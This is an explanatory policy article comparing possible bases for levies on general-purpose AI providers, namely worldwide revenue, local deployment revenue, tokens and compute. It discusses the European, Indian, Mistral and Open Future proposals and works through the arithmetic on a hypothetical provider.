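# Choosing the base for revenue levies on general-purpose AI providers

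## What a levy on AI providers is and what it can be charged on

A levy on general-purpose AI providers is a compulsory charge on companies that develop AI models usable for many tasks and place them on the market, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The proceeds go to a stated purpose, such as journalism, culture, open knowledge, public oversight of AI or safety research. Legislators have to choose the quantity from which the levy is calculated, which tax lawyers call the base.

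A levy on AI providers can be charged on four main bases. A government can take a percentage of a provider's revenue from all countries (a worldwide-revenue fee), for which one current proposal names a rate of 5 to 7%. It can instead take a percentage of deployment revenue, which comes from supplying AI services to users, usually those in the country charging the levy. It can also charge for usage, counted in tokens, the units of text or other data that models take in and produce, or for compute, the computing power used to train and run the models.

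*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts other possible taxes by who would pay: ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers who automate, and five on businesses and wealthy people in general. Some proposals for sharing AI's gains use no base of this sort. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time tax requiring the largest AI companies to give half of their stock to a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, similarly proposes a single payment in equity. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) defines a windfall clause as an AI company's voluntary promise to share its gains broadly if it achieves a transformative breakthrough, so the clause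 costs the company nothing until extraordinary profits arrive.

### From the chip to the user

Suppose a lawyer asks a contract-review app to summarise a lease. The company behind the app has no model of its own, so it sends the lease to a host, a company that runs models and sells access to them. The host charges a price per million tokens for both the lease it receives and the summary it returns. It runs the model on specialised chips, made by a company such as Nvidia, in a data centre that it owns or rents. A provider trained the model months earlier on a great many such chips, and either acts as the host itself or takes a share of what the host earns.

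One company often fills several of these roles. Google develops Gemini, runs it in its own data centres and sells it to the public, so much of the chain involves no sale to an outsider. OpenAI has relied more on an outside supplier. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, which was both its largest source of compute and one of its investors.

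A charge on compute applies at the start of the supply chain. It can be based on chips, chip-hours, electricity or the money spent on any of them, and it can cover both training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests). A usage fee applies at the host, where the tokens pass through. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a charge on customers' tokens therefore misses most of the work of developing a model.

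A levy on deployment revenue applies whenever someone in the levying country pays for an AI service. The payment might be the lawyer's subscription to the app or the app company's token bill from the host. If the law charges both, it charges the same work twice, and the levy on the token bill becomes part of the app's price, which is then levied too. Economists call this cascading. To prevent it, Korinek and Lockwood would charge tokens only at the retail level and exempt sales between businesses.

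A fee on worldwide revenue applies to the provider's whole business, not to a particular link in the AI supply chain. For a conglomerate, it covers revenue from search advertising or phone sales as well as AI.

In practice the links are hard to separate. Almost every company that builds on someone else's model trains it further for its own purposes, and Faivre and Cen ask whether that makes the company a developer too. If the law treats it as one, a charge on training could push small firms to use off-the-shelf models as they are, even when adapting them would be useful.

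### Taxes, fees, revenue and profit

A levy can be a tax or a regulatory fee. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many international tax standards, defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments to the general government or to a supranational authority". "Unrequited" means that the payer gets nothing specific back in proportion to the payment. Firms pay regulatory fees to help fund their own supervision. American tobacco companies, for example, pay such fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's work on tobacco, which Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent for AI.

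A levy can take a percentage of the price, which economists call an ad valorem charge, or a fixed sum for each unit sold. If the price of a token halves and customers buy the same number, a percentage charge raises half as much as before, while a per-unit charge raises the same amount.

Gross revenue is everything customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. Ordinary corporate income tax applies to profit. A levy on gross revenue ignores costs, so the share of profit it takes depends on the payer's margin. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter of 2026. If prices and costs had stayed the same, a 3% levy on revenue would have taken a fifth of that adjusted profit, and all the profit of a company with a 3% margin.

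The company that sends a levy to the government may not be the one that bears its cost. The law names a taxpayer, who owes the levy, and a remitter, who transfers it to the government. With a sales tax, the buyer is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter. Economists use "incidence" to describe who bears the cost once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted, and "pass-through" is the share that reaches customers as higher prices. A host that owes 5 cents per million tokens and raises its price by 4 cents has passed through 80% of the levy.

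### Why the question arose

The leading AI specialists pay little tax on profits. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, now part of SpaceX, pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States because they are not profitable. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to accounts that capefearadvisors treat as reported rather than filed. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion, but net losses of that size can be misleading. The company's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on its convertible notes. Its operating loss was only $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. SpaceX has since become profitable, earning $4.4 billion in the third quarter, though mainly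 because of satellites and the leasing of computing power (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses*). Profitable technology companies also pay less tax than they did, because a 2025 law lets them deduct the cost of investments immediately. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) puts Microsoft's current tax bill at $2.5 billion, down from $14.1 billion a year earlier, even though its income rose sharply. A levy on revenue would raise money even when a provider makes a loss. At 1%, it would have raised $170 million from Anthropic's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue.

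Meanwhile, the list of things to pay for has grown. Developers trained their models on the information commons, the publicly accessible body of knowledge and culture, and Faivre and Cen describe creative works being used in commercial training without the usual ways for creators to control reuse or charge for it. Oversight also needs money. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, with up to $10 million for the federal centre that works on AI standards. Faivre and Cen argue that a charge on the industry would be a steadier source of funding than annual votes. Some proposals go well beyond AI's own inputs and risks. Representative Greg Casar's token-tax bill would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Not everyone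 sees a need for new kinds of tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that AI still generates income and consumption, which governments already know how to tax.

### Tests for a base

The four bases differ on five questions:

- Can officials measure it? An auditor needs records to check. Utilities already meter electricity, whereas Holtz-Eakin doubts that anyone can say what one token is when software can split and rearrange data at will.
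- Does it follow the value that the provider earns? A million tokens from a cheap model and a million from an expensive one count the same under a per-unit charge, though the provider earns far more from the expensive model.
- What behaviour does it change? Companies economise on whatever the law charges. In Faivre and Cen's example, a tax on electricity use encourages data centres to use less of it, and a tax on reserved electricity capacity encourages them to keep their demand steady.
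- How easily can companies avoid it? They may move computation abroad, relabel AI revenue as something else, or build in-house what they used to buy.
- Can several countries use it together? Worldwide revenue is the same figure in every capital, so ten countries charging 5% each would between them claim half of it. Revenue from users in one country appears only once, provided that governments agree on where the users are.

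A base can pass one of these tests and fail another. Electricity, for example, is easy to measure, but the amount a model uses is only loosely related to what customers pay for its answers.

### An invented provider

The table compares the bases using one set of figures for a hypothetical large technology group. The group develops a general-purpose model, runs it, and sells access to it alongside older businesses such as advertising and devices. The figures assume one average price for input and output tokens, and they count compute used for inference but not training. The right-hand column gives the charge that would raise $20 million from the group in a year.

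| Quantity | Amount in one year | Charge that raises $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Group revenue, worldwide | $100 billion | 0.02% |
| AI revenue, worldwide | $20 billion | 0.1% |
| AI revenue in the levying country | $2 billion | 1% |
| Tokens behind that $2 billion, at $5 per million | 400 trillion | 5 cents per million tokens |
| Compute to serve those tokens | $1 billion | 2% |

Percentage rates on different bases therefore can't be compared directly. A 1% fee raises $1 billion if charged on the group's worldwide revenue, but $20 million if charged on its AI revenue in the levying country. The hypothetical group's $20 billion of annual AI revenue is only slightly more than Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, so the group is not an especially large AI business.

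### Proposals by base

In May 2026 Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress. By the end of August members had introduced at least three bills, counting the Sanders share levy. *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (McElroy, 2026) reported that by then a British think tank had also suggested a token tax to help fill a gap in the public finances. The table sorts American proposals by base. Their terms come from Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), the Tax Foundation (a centre-right research group) and works already named.

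| Base | Proposer | Date | Rate or form | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-industry revenue or profit | Senator Mark Kelly | By May 2026 | Mechanism open | Fund to reinvest in workers | Tax Foundation; Bloomberg Government |
| Revenue from AI services to consumers | Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists | January 2026 | No rate named | Replace revenue from taxes on labour | Korinek and Lockwood |
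| Tokens | Tom Steyer, candidate for governor of California | By May 2026 | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data | Sovereign wealth fund | Bloomberg Government |
| Tokens | Mallory McMorrow, Michigan state senator | By June 2026 | Charge on commercial use | Apprenticeships | Roll Call |
| Tokens | Representative Greg Casar | August 2026 | Rate tied to the unemployment rate | Job creation programmes | Leddy |
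| Compute: data-centre energy | Senator Elizabeth Warren | May 2026 | Excise on energy use | Health care, jobs and education | Roll Call |
| Compute: data-centre electricity | Representative Andrea Salinas | August 2026 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, for sites over 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure | Leddy |
| Compute: data-centre receipts | Senator Ron Wyden | August 2026 | Share of operators' gross receipts | Aid to people whom AI's economic effects harm | Leddy |

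## A flat fee on worldwide revenue

A flat fee on worldwide revenue is simple to calculate because officials don't have to work out where users live, how many tokens they bought or what the service cost to run.

The revenue figure is also hard to manipulate. A large group adds up the sales of all its subsidiaries in its consolidated accounts, leaving out what they sell to one another, and an outside auditor checks the total. If the group moves sales from an Irish subsidiary to one in Singapore, the total stays the same. A group can reduce its profit taxes more easily, because a subsidiary in a high-tax country can shift profit to one in a low-tax country by paying it royalties or interest.

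A government could also introduce the fee quickly, since regulators already use worldwide turnover to set fines. The EU's AI Act, for example, caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The European proposal

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed the fee of 5 to 7% while drafting the Parliament's report on AI and copyright. The Parliament prepared the report on its own initiative, so the report could ask the European Commission to act but couldn't change the law. In June 2025, *Draft Report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2025) called in German for a "sofortige, einfache, pauschale Urheberrechtsvergütung dieser Nutzung von ggfls. 5-7% des weltweiten Umsatzes". The official English version has an "immediate, simple, flat-rate copyright fee" of "5 to 7% of global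 turnover". The English leaves out "ggfls.", which means "possibly" or "where appropriate", so the rate looks firmer than in the German.

AI companies would have paid the fee until the EU adopted permanent rules. Voss wanted the fee to compensate for the value these companies earn from European creators' work, and to keep that value in Europe. He doubted that a licensing market would include everyone, because AI companies don't need every publisher's work and can pass over those that ask for money. For a large provider, the annual fee would have exceeded the highest fine the AI Act allows for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

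The percentage appeared only in Voss's explanatory statement. The draft resolution called on the Commission to "immediately impose a remuneration obligation" on providers, but it named neither a rate nor a base. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), an opinion piece from a European digital-policy think tank, asked "whose revenue is being taxed, and revenue derived from what specific activity?" The base could be the turnover of the company that trained the model, its parent group, or every company selling a service built on it. For a specialist such as Anthropic, the first two are nearly the same. The invented group in the previous section has worldwide revenue of $100 billion, $20 billion of it from AI, and separating the AI revenue from the rest requires additional rules.

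Some of the people Voss meant to help also had doubts. A German authors' group called the fee "bold but legally ambiguous" in urheber.info's *Statement on the Draft JURI Report by MEP Axel Voss* (2025).

By the time the Parliament voted, its members had turned against flat payments. The legal affairs committee approved a revised text in January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (Lacourt, 2026). The draft had told the Commission to impose an obligation at once, but the final text asked it to "examine whether there is a possible solution" for paying for past uses. Members also opposed giving providers a global licence to train their models "in exchange for a flat-rate payment". They wanted rightsholders and AI companies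 to negotiate prices that reflect the works' value.

Voss (2026) nevertheless kept the 5 to 7% fee in the explanatory statement of *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The Parliament doesn't vote on that statement, which is the drafter's own responsibility. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted both the fee and the rejection of flat-rate licences in its summary of the report, but only the rejection is the Parliament's position.

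The vote has limited bearing on levies in general. Members objected to a flat payment that would buy permission to use copyrighted works, since it would take pricing away from the owners. The resolution doesn't deal with a fee to fund public oversight or safety research, which would buy no such permission. Open Future thinks the Parliament's preferred remedy will fail. In its *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), Paul Keller points out that rightsholders can already negotiate collectively, and that AI developers have had little reason to deal with them because training on public material carries little legal risk. He would prefer a levy on revenue from deployed AI services.

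The European Commission's written reply to the Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, proposed no levy, either interim or permanent. The Commission was already preparing a review of the EU's 2019 copyright directive and finishing a study on a register where owners could refuse the use of their works. It also promised to explore new measures to help the two sides reach licences and ways to strengthen enforcement. It offered nothing beyond these measures on payment for past uses.

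### India's royalty on global AI revenue

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the country's copyright office, has published a more detailed plan. A committee it appointed in April 2025 set out the plan that December in a working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (DPIIT, 2025). AI developers would get a licence to train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and copyright owners couldn't refuse. In return, developers would pay an annual royalty on the revenue from the resulting AI systems.

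The royalty is a percentage of the "gross global revenue (excluding taxes)" that a developer earns from commercialising the system. The base is therefore worldwide but covers only AI revenue, so for the invented group it would be $20 billion, not $100 billion. *Generative AI copyright licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, omits this limit and describes the royalty as a share of AI companies' "global gross revenue".

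The committee didn't propose a rate. A second committee of officials and outside experts, with one member each from the rightsholders and the AI developers, would set the rate and review it every three years. Anyone affected could challenge the rate in court. Developers would owe nothing until they earned revenue, but the royalty would also apply to systems they had trained before the law took effect.

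The committee chose a flat percentage because nobody can reliably measure how much a particular work contributes to a model. It cited an Indian precedent in which FM radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. That precedent supports a percentage, but it supports a worldwide base less strongly, because the stations earned that revenue by advertising to an Indian audience.

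India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology supported the plan but wanted to exempt companies below a minimum revenue. Most of the committee disagreed because a start-up with little revenue would pay little anyway. However, a start-up could owe this small sum while making a loss.

The plan also leaves the size of the royalty open when one company licenses a model from another. The developer must ensure that either it or its licensee pays, but the two have different revenues. If a contract-review app charges lawyers $100 and pays the model's developer $20, a 5% royalty would be $5 if the app company pays it and $1 if the developer does.

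A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money. Its members would be organisations of rightsholders, one for each class of work, such as music or film. CRCAT would divide each developer's payment among the classes according to how heavily the developer had used them in training. The member organisations would pay individual owners who had registered their works.

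Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted the law to allow training without payment unless owners opted out. Industry groups called the plan a "tax or levy on innovation", according to Creative First, a film-sector advocacy site. Creative First also opposes the plan, because creators would lose the right to refuse to let their work be used for training.

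Other critics doubt that the money would reach those creators. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), a submission from a policy research centre in Bengaluru, gives the example of a labour welfare fund that collected 52 billion rupees without paying it out. The institution also objects that a government-mandated body can't find the right royalty without a market to show what the works are worth. But the committee rejected negotiated prices because developers would have to bargain with millions of owners, many of whom no organisation represents. That reason for a single licence would remain even if negotiation produced more accurate royalties.

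Scaria, a law professor at the National Law School of India University, raises a more basic problem. A compulsory licence normally permits something that would otherwise infringe copyright, as when a radio station plays a song. Indian law hasn't settled whether training infringes copyright, so the government might be charging for a permission that developers don't need. He concludes that the royalty is really a tax on AI developers. He therefore sees no reason to give the proceeds mainly to big music labels and publishers, and suggests that India call the royalty an AI tax and spend the money more widely.

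The Delhi High Court has since added to the doubts. Justice Amit Bansal ruled in a case that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI, and *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes his ruling as the first Indian decision on whether training infringes copyright. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing large language models would become unviable if developers needed licences from many sources. Thyagarajan presents this as a disagreement with the DPIIT paper, but the committee designed its single licence to avoid that problem. The court's point about cost is therefore a stronger objection to separate licences than to one royalty paid to one collector.

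The plan has made little visible progress. The committee had promised a second paper, on the copyright status of AI output, by February 2026. In October the paper was still not ready and the committee had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### What 5% means in one country

A levy set at a low percentage of worldwide revenue can take a very high percentage of what a company earns in the country that charges it. The table applies a 5% rate to the invented group.

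| Base | Amount | Fee at 5% | Fee as a share of AI revenue in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group revenue, worldwide | $100 billion | $5 billion | 250% |
| AI revenue, worldwide | $20 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| AI revenue in the country | $2 billion | $100 million | 5% |

If the base is the group's whole revenue, the fee is two and a half times what the group earns from AI in the country. The group would be better off withdrawing its AI services there, if that ended its liability. Limiting the base to AI revenue reduces the fee to $1 billion, but the group also spends $1 billion on computing power to serve its customers there. The fee would take everything left after that, leaving nothing for staff or for training the model.

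The fee is a heavier burden in smaller markets. As a share of local AI revenue, it equals the rate divided by the country's share of the provider's worldwide AI revenue. The levying country here accounts for a tenth of the group's AI revenue, so a 5% fee takes 50% of local AI revenue. In a country that accounts for 1%, the same fee would take 500%. If the EU accounted for a quarter, the fee would take 20%, which is heavy but might not drive a provider out. Voss was therefore proposing the fee for one of the few markets where a provider might pay it and stay.

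The fee has less effect on how much a provider sells once it has decided to stay. An extra $100 of sales in the country adds only $5 to the bill, the same as an extra $100 of sales anywhere else. But a provider deciding whether to enter a small market would owe the fee on everything it already earns abroad.

### Several countries at once

Because each country charges its fee on the same worldwide revenue, twenty fees of 5% would take all of it. A provider's profit would run out much sooner. At Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%, three such fees would leave no profit if prices and costs stayed the same. A single EU-wide fee would count once, but if the 27 member states each charged 5%, they would claim 135% of worldwide revenue. Charging for sales made in other countries also risks trade retaliation.

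Countries could let a provider deduct fees it pays elsewhere. That would stop the total from rising, but the countries would have to agree on who charges first. If all of them set the same rate and gave full credit for earlier payments, the first country would collect the whole fee and the others nothing.

The usual reply is that each country should charge only its own share of worldwide revenue. If the share follows sales, this solves the problem, but it turns the fee into a levy on local revenue. The invented group makes a tenth of its AI sales in the levying country, so the country would take 5% of a tenth of $20 billion, which is $100 million. It would get the same amount by charging 5% on the $2 billion of local revenue. Officials would also have to find out where the customers are, which the worldwide fee was meant to avoid.

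A country could calculate its share in some other way, such as by population, but the shares add up to 100% only if every country uses the same measure. Suppose one country has 10% of sales and 2% of the population, and another has 3% of sales and 18% of the population. If each chooses the measure that gives it the larger share, together they claim 28%, although they have only 13% of sales and 20% of the population.

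Voss's argument for the fee suggests a third measure, the share of a model's value that comes from European works. This measure would best fit the purpose of the payment, but nobody knows how to calculate it, so the DPIIT committee chose a flat percentage.

Apportioning by country also doesn't settle whether the fee should cover the group's other businesses. If the group earns $6 billion in a country from all its products, a 5% fee on that revenue is $300 million, most of it charged on advertising and devices.

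### Two fees that regulators already charge

Britain and the EU both use worldwide figures to charge technology companies for their own supervision. The rates are far lower than 5%, because the regulators collect only enough to cover their costs.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom charges a fee to providers whose qualifying worldwide revenue is at least £250 million. "Qualifying" revenue comes from the parts of a service that the Act regulates, such as a social network or a search engine, so a group's unrelated businesses don't count. Providers with less than £10 million of qualifying revenue in the UK are exempt. The fee therefore applies to a defined activity and requires a minimum level of local business, both of which Voss left open.

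Ofcom starts with its costs and works out the percentage that will cover them. If a regulator needed $100 million and the companies it charged had combined qualifying revenue of $500 billion, the rate would be 0.02%. An AI fee at the same rate would cost the invented group $4 million on its $20 billion of AI revenue. If twenty countries charged that fee, the group would pay 0.4% in total, or $80 million. The group could afford that, but each country would get only enough to pay for a regulator. Voss's fee would raise at least $1 billion from the same revenue.

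The EU uses worldwide income to cap its fee. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the Commission divides its supervision costs among the largest platforms and search engines, mainly by their number of users in the EU. Each company's fee is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, although Insurance Journal (2025) reports that percentage as the fee itself. If the invented group had a net income of $10 billion, it would pay at most $5 million. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

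Because net income is profit, a company that makes a loss has a cap of zero and pays nothing, however many users it has. That would be a serious weakness in a fee on loss-making AI providers. Ofcom's fee avoids this problem by using revenue.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees and won on procedural grounds in September 2025. *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions to each company. The EU's General Court held that the method was essential to the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission makes under powers in the law and that the Parliament and the member states can block. The judges found no error in the obligation to pay. They annulled the decisions but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments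 became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

The Commission called this a formal correction. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) reports that the court didn't decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside companies' data to count users. The parties had two months and ten days to appeal. If neither did, the 12 months ended in November 2026.

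## A levy on revenue from AI services sold in one market

A country can also limit its levy to what providers earn from AI services sold to its own users. The hypothetical group earns $2 billion a year from such sales in the levying country, so a 1.5% levy would raise $30 million and a 3% levy would raise $60 million. Unlike fees on worldwide revenue, these levies need not charge the same revenue more than once when several countries adopt them.

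### Why charge when the service is sold

Paul Keller, Open Future's director of policy, has argued for this base since 2025. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) proposed a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. Open Future described the base as revenue from "AI systems or other types of service" that are "based on models trained on publicly available information".

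In a 2026 essay for the website Bot Populi, Keller argued for charging companies for selling a service rather than for training a model. When a developer copies a work for training, nobody knows whether the model will ever earn anything. Once the service is on the market, officials can measure its revenue, and the company has income from which to pay. Like India's committee, Keller also considers it too costly to bargain with every owner and too hard to trace a model's earnings to particular works.

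Suppose a developer spends $50 million training a model that nobody buys. A charge on training would add to the developer's loss, while a levy on revenue would raise nothing. If the model instead earned $2 billion in the country imposing the levy, a 1.5% levy would raise $30 million, regardless of what the training had cost.

This timing also protects research, because a university that trains a model and never sells it owes nothing, and officials don't have to decide whether its work counts as research. The levy would also need fewer records than a licensing system, in which owners have to know which works a developer used. Open Future argued in 2025 that a levy could be based on the assumption that models were trained on protected works, so developers wouldn't have to list them.

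Keller makes a stronger case for when to charge the levy than for how much to charge. A provider's revenue also depends on its chips, engineers and sales staff, so it doesn't measure how much the training data contributed. A provider that doubled its sales by hiring better salespeople would pay twice as much without using any more public material. The rate therefore has to be a political choice, and Open Future did not specify one in 2025. Keller also accepts that copyright licensing may work better for music and film. He would let owners keep setting terms when an AI service retrieves their work to answer a question.

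He finds similar reasoning in *Copyright and AI* (2025), which the British copyright research centre CREATe wrote in response to a UK government consultation. The paper recommended letting anyone copy works for research until a product enters the market, when duties to disclose training material and obtain licences would begin. It also recommended giving authors and performers a right to a share of what their publishers and producers earn from AI licences.

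CREATe's proposal has the same timing as Keller's but uses licences instead of a levy. A developer would negotiate after building the model, so an owner whose work was in it could hold out for a high price, since removing the work might mean retraining the model. A levy avoids this problem by setting one rate for everyone.

*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British proposal, would also make payment a condition of selling in the market. Companies could train and deploy AI only if they paid a compulsory levy and opened their records to audit.

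### Mistral's offer

In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, also came out in favour of such a levy, which his own company would have to pay. He argued in a Financial Times article, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, that Europe's copyright rules were failing both creators and developers. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. Mensch called this opt-out system unworkable, because copies keep spreading online while the legal protections remain patchy. He also complained that American and Chinese rivals train their models at home under looser rules.

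Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes a proposal for such a levy at length. Every company that supplies AI models commercially in Europe, including foreign companies, would pay it. The proceeds would go to a central European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, the law would protect providers from liability for training on material accessible online. Creators and AI companies could still agree licences for other uses.

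Mistral AI set out the same terms in a policy playbook, which gives no rate. Press reports give different figures. In an AFP report carried by Columbia Gorge News, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's external affairs chief, said the company was suggesting 1 to 1.5% of revenue. Tech.eu mentioned a range of 1 to 5%, which Mistral hadn't confirmed, and *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (Torregano, 2026) gave 3 to 5%. Herblin-Stoop's figure is the most reliable because she spoke for the company.

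The playbook also doesn't say whether its "revenue-based" levy counts revenue from outside Europe. At 1.5%, the invented group would owe $30 million on its AI revenue in the levying country, or $300 million on its AI revenue worldwide. Mensch wanted equal treatment within the European market, which suggests he meant European revenue.

Mistral has a direct interest in the protection from liability. A month before Mensch's article, the French news site Mediapart accused the company of training on copyrighted books, including *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral told AFP that it respected opt-outs, but that popular works appear online so often that they are difficult to exclude completely. Protection for training on anything accessible online might cover those copies, even if someone had posted them illegally.

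Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim of this kind brought by authors. A provider paying a 1.5% levy would owe that much only if its European revenue reached $100 billion.

American providers might gain less from the bargain. If EU copyright law doesn't apply to training in the United States, they would pay the same rate as Mistral for protection they need less. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the European Parliament called in a March 2026 resolution for EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. Under that rule, the protection would be valuable to foreign providers too.

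### How rightsholders answered

Dan Conway, chief executive of the UK Publishers Association, rejected the levy in an open letter to Mensch. "Commercial licensing and copyright is the way to go", he wrote, according to the International Publishers Association's *IPA members in France, Denmark and the UK have all been active*. He said Mistral should expect to pay for content just as it pays for staff and electricity. Producers also preferred voluntary licences, but Torregano reported that Sacem, the French music authors' society, cautiously welcomed the levy.

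Some objections concern who would get the money. ITPro noted that Mistral's fund would support the arts without paying individual creators for their work. The Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão raised the same concern in a commentary, and also questioned whether legislators could define "publicly available online" precisely enough to survive a court challenge.

Other creators don't want AI companies to use their work at any price, so a higher levy wouldn't satisfy them. The European Writers' Council, in its feedback on Voss's report, rejected all mandatory licences, including collective ones. In its surveys, more than half of its members wanted the right to refuse any use, and only about 15% were ready to license their work.

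Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* explains that a levy replaces copyright owners' exclusive right over training with a right to payment. The article compares this with GPT-NL, a Dutch language model project that uses only licensed material. Its contracts work much like a levy, but participation is voluntary. The large commercial developers, whose revenue would make such a system worthwhile, would not choose to join.

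Some collecting societies, which license works and distribute the income, seemed more open to a levy. Mistral's general counsel, Blanche Savary de Beauregard, called a universal levy a serious option at a conference in Versailles in May 2026. *Notes from Versailles* (Stoica, 2026) records a reply from Burak Ozgen, deputy manager of GESAC, which represents European authors' societies. Ozgen said it was a substantive shift for an AI developer to accept that a levy was necessary. He added that Europe already uses levies to compensate copyright owners for private copying and photocopying, and that collecting societies distribute the money. Those levies show that the societies can pay out the proceeds, but photocopier levies fall on equipment, so they offer little guidance on how to measure AI revenue.

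A month later, GESAC (2026) asked the European Commission for payment, based on authors' rights and licensing, from AI services and from the platforms, broadcasters and venues that use AI output. Mistral's levy would apply only to the companies that supply the models.

### Open Future's revised base

In November 2026, after consulting Mistral, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and others, Open Future published a new version of its proposal, *Sharing the Value of AI training*. It would charge a percentage of "the EU revenue from the supply of model access". The levy would apply to anyone who commercially supplies access to a model trained on public content, wherever the company is based or trained the model. The money would go into a single EU fund.

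This base is narrower than the one in Open Future's 2025 proposal. Suppose the contract-review app takes $100 from lawyers and pays a host $20 for access to a model. The 2025 wording covers the full $100, because the app is a service based on a model, so a 1.5% levy would be $1.50. The 2026 wording covers only the $20 for model access, which reduces the levy to 30 cents. Open Future hasn't settled how to measure "deemed model access", which presumably covers companies that build their own model into a product without selling access to it separately.

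In exchange for the levy, owners could no longer opt publicly available content out of training. They could still put their work behind a paywall and license it. But a writer could not let people read an essay for free and also keep AI companies from training on it.

Creators would gain a legal claim to payment that they couldn't sign away, and collecting societies would enforce it for them. Creative Commons' submission *Key Issues* (2026) supports a levy to finance an open information fund, but without such a claim.

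EU governments have also begun to press for creators to be paid. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported a joint appeal in November. In December thirteen countries asked the Commission to consider a legal right to payment for creators whose works go into AI development, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) says Germany led the initiative. A right to payment could operate through licences or a levy, so it wouldn't by itself determine the base for a levy.

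### How officials would assess the levy

Several countries already charge digital services taxes, which take a percentage of the gross revenue that large technology companies earn from local users. The UK introduced a 2% tax in 2020 on search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, mainly on online advertising and marketplaces. An AI levy could use much of the same procedure once the law defined an AI service.

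Officials first determine which companies are large enough to owe the tax. The British tax applies only if a group earns more than £500 million a year worldwide from the services covered, and more than £25 million of that from UK users. The worldwide threshold excludes smaller companies, and the local one excludes large companies with little business in Britain. France originally set its thresholds at €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

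The UK also exempts the first £25 million of every group's UK revenue. A group with £26 million pays 2% of £1 million, or £20,000. Without the exemption, its bill would jump from nothing to more than £500,000 as it crossed the threshold. Exempting the first $25 million would reduce a 3% levy on the invented group by only $750,000.

The provider then works out which revenue came from local users. Under the British tax, UK users are individuals who are normally in the UK and businesses established there. Companies can use evidence such as billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. France calculates a share of worldwide revenue. If a service earns €1 billion worldwide and 8% of the relevant activity involves users in France, the French base is €80 million.

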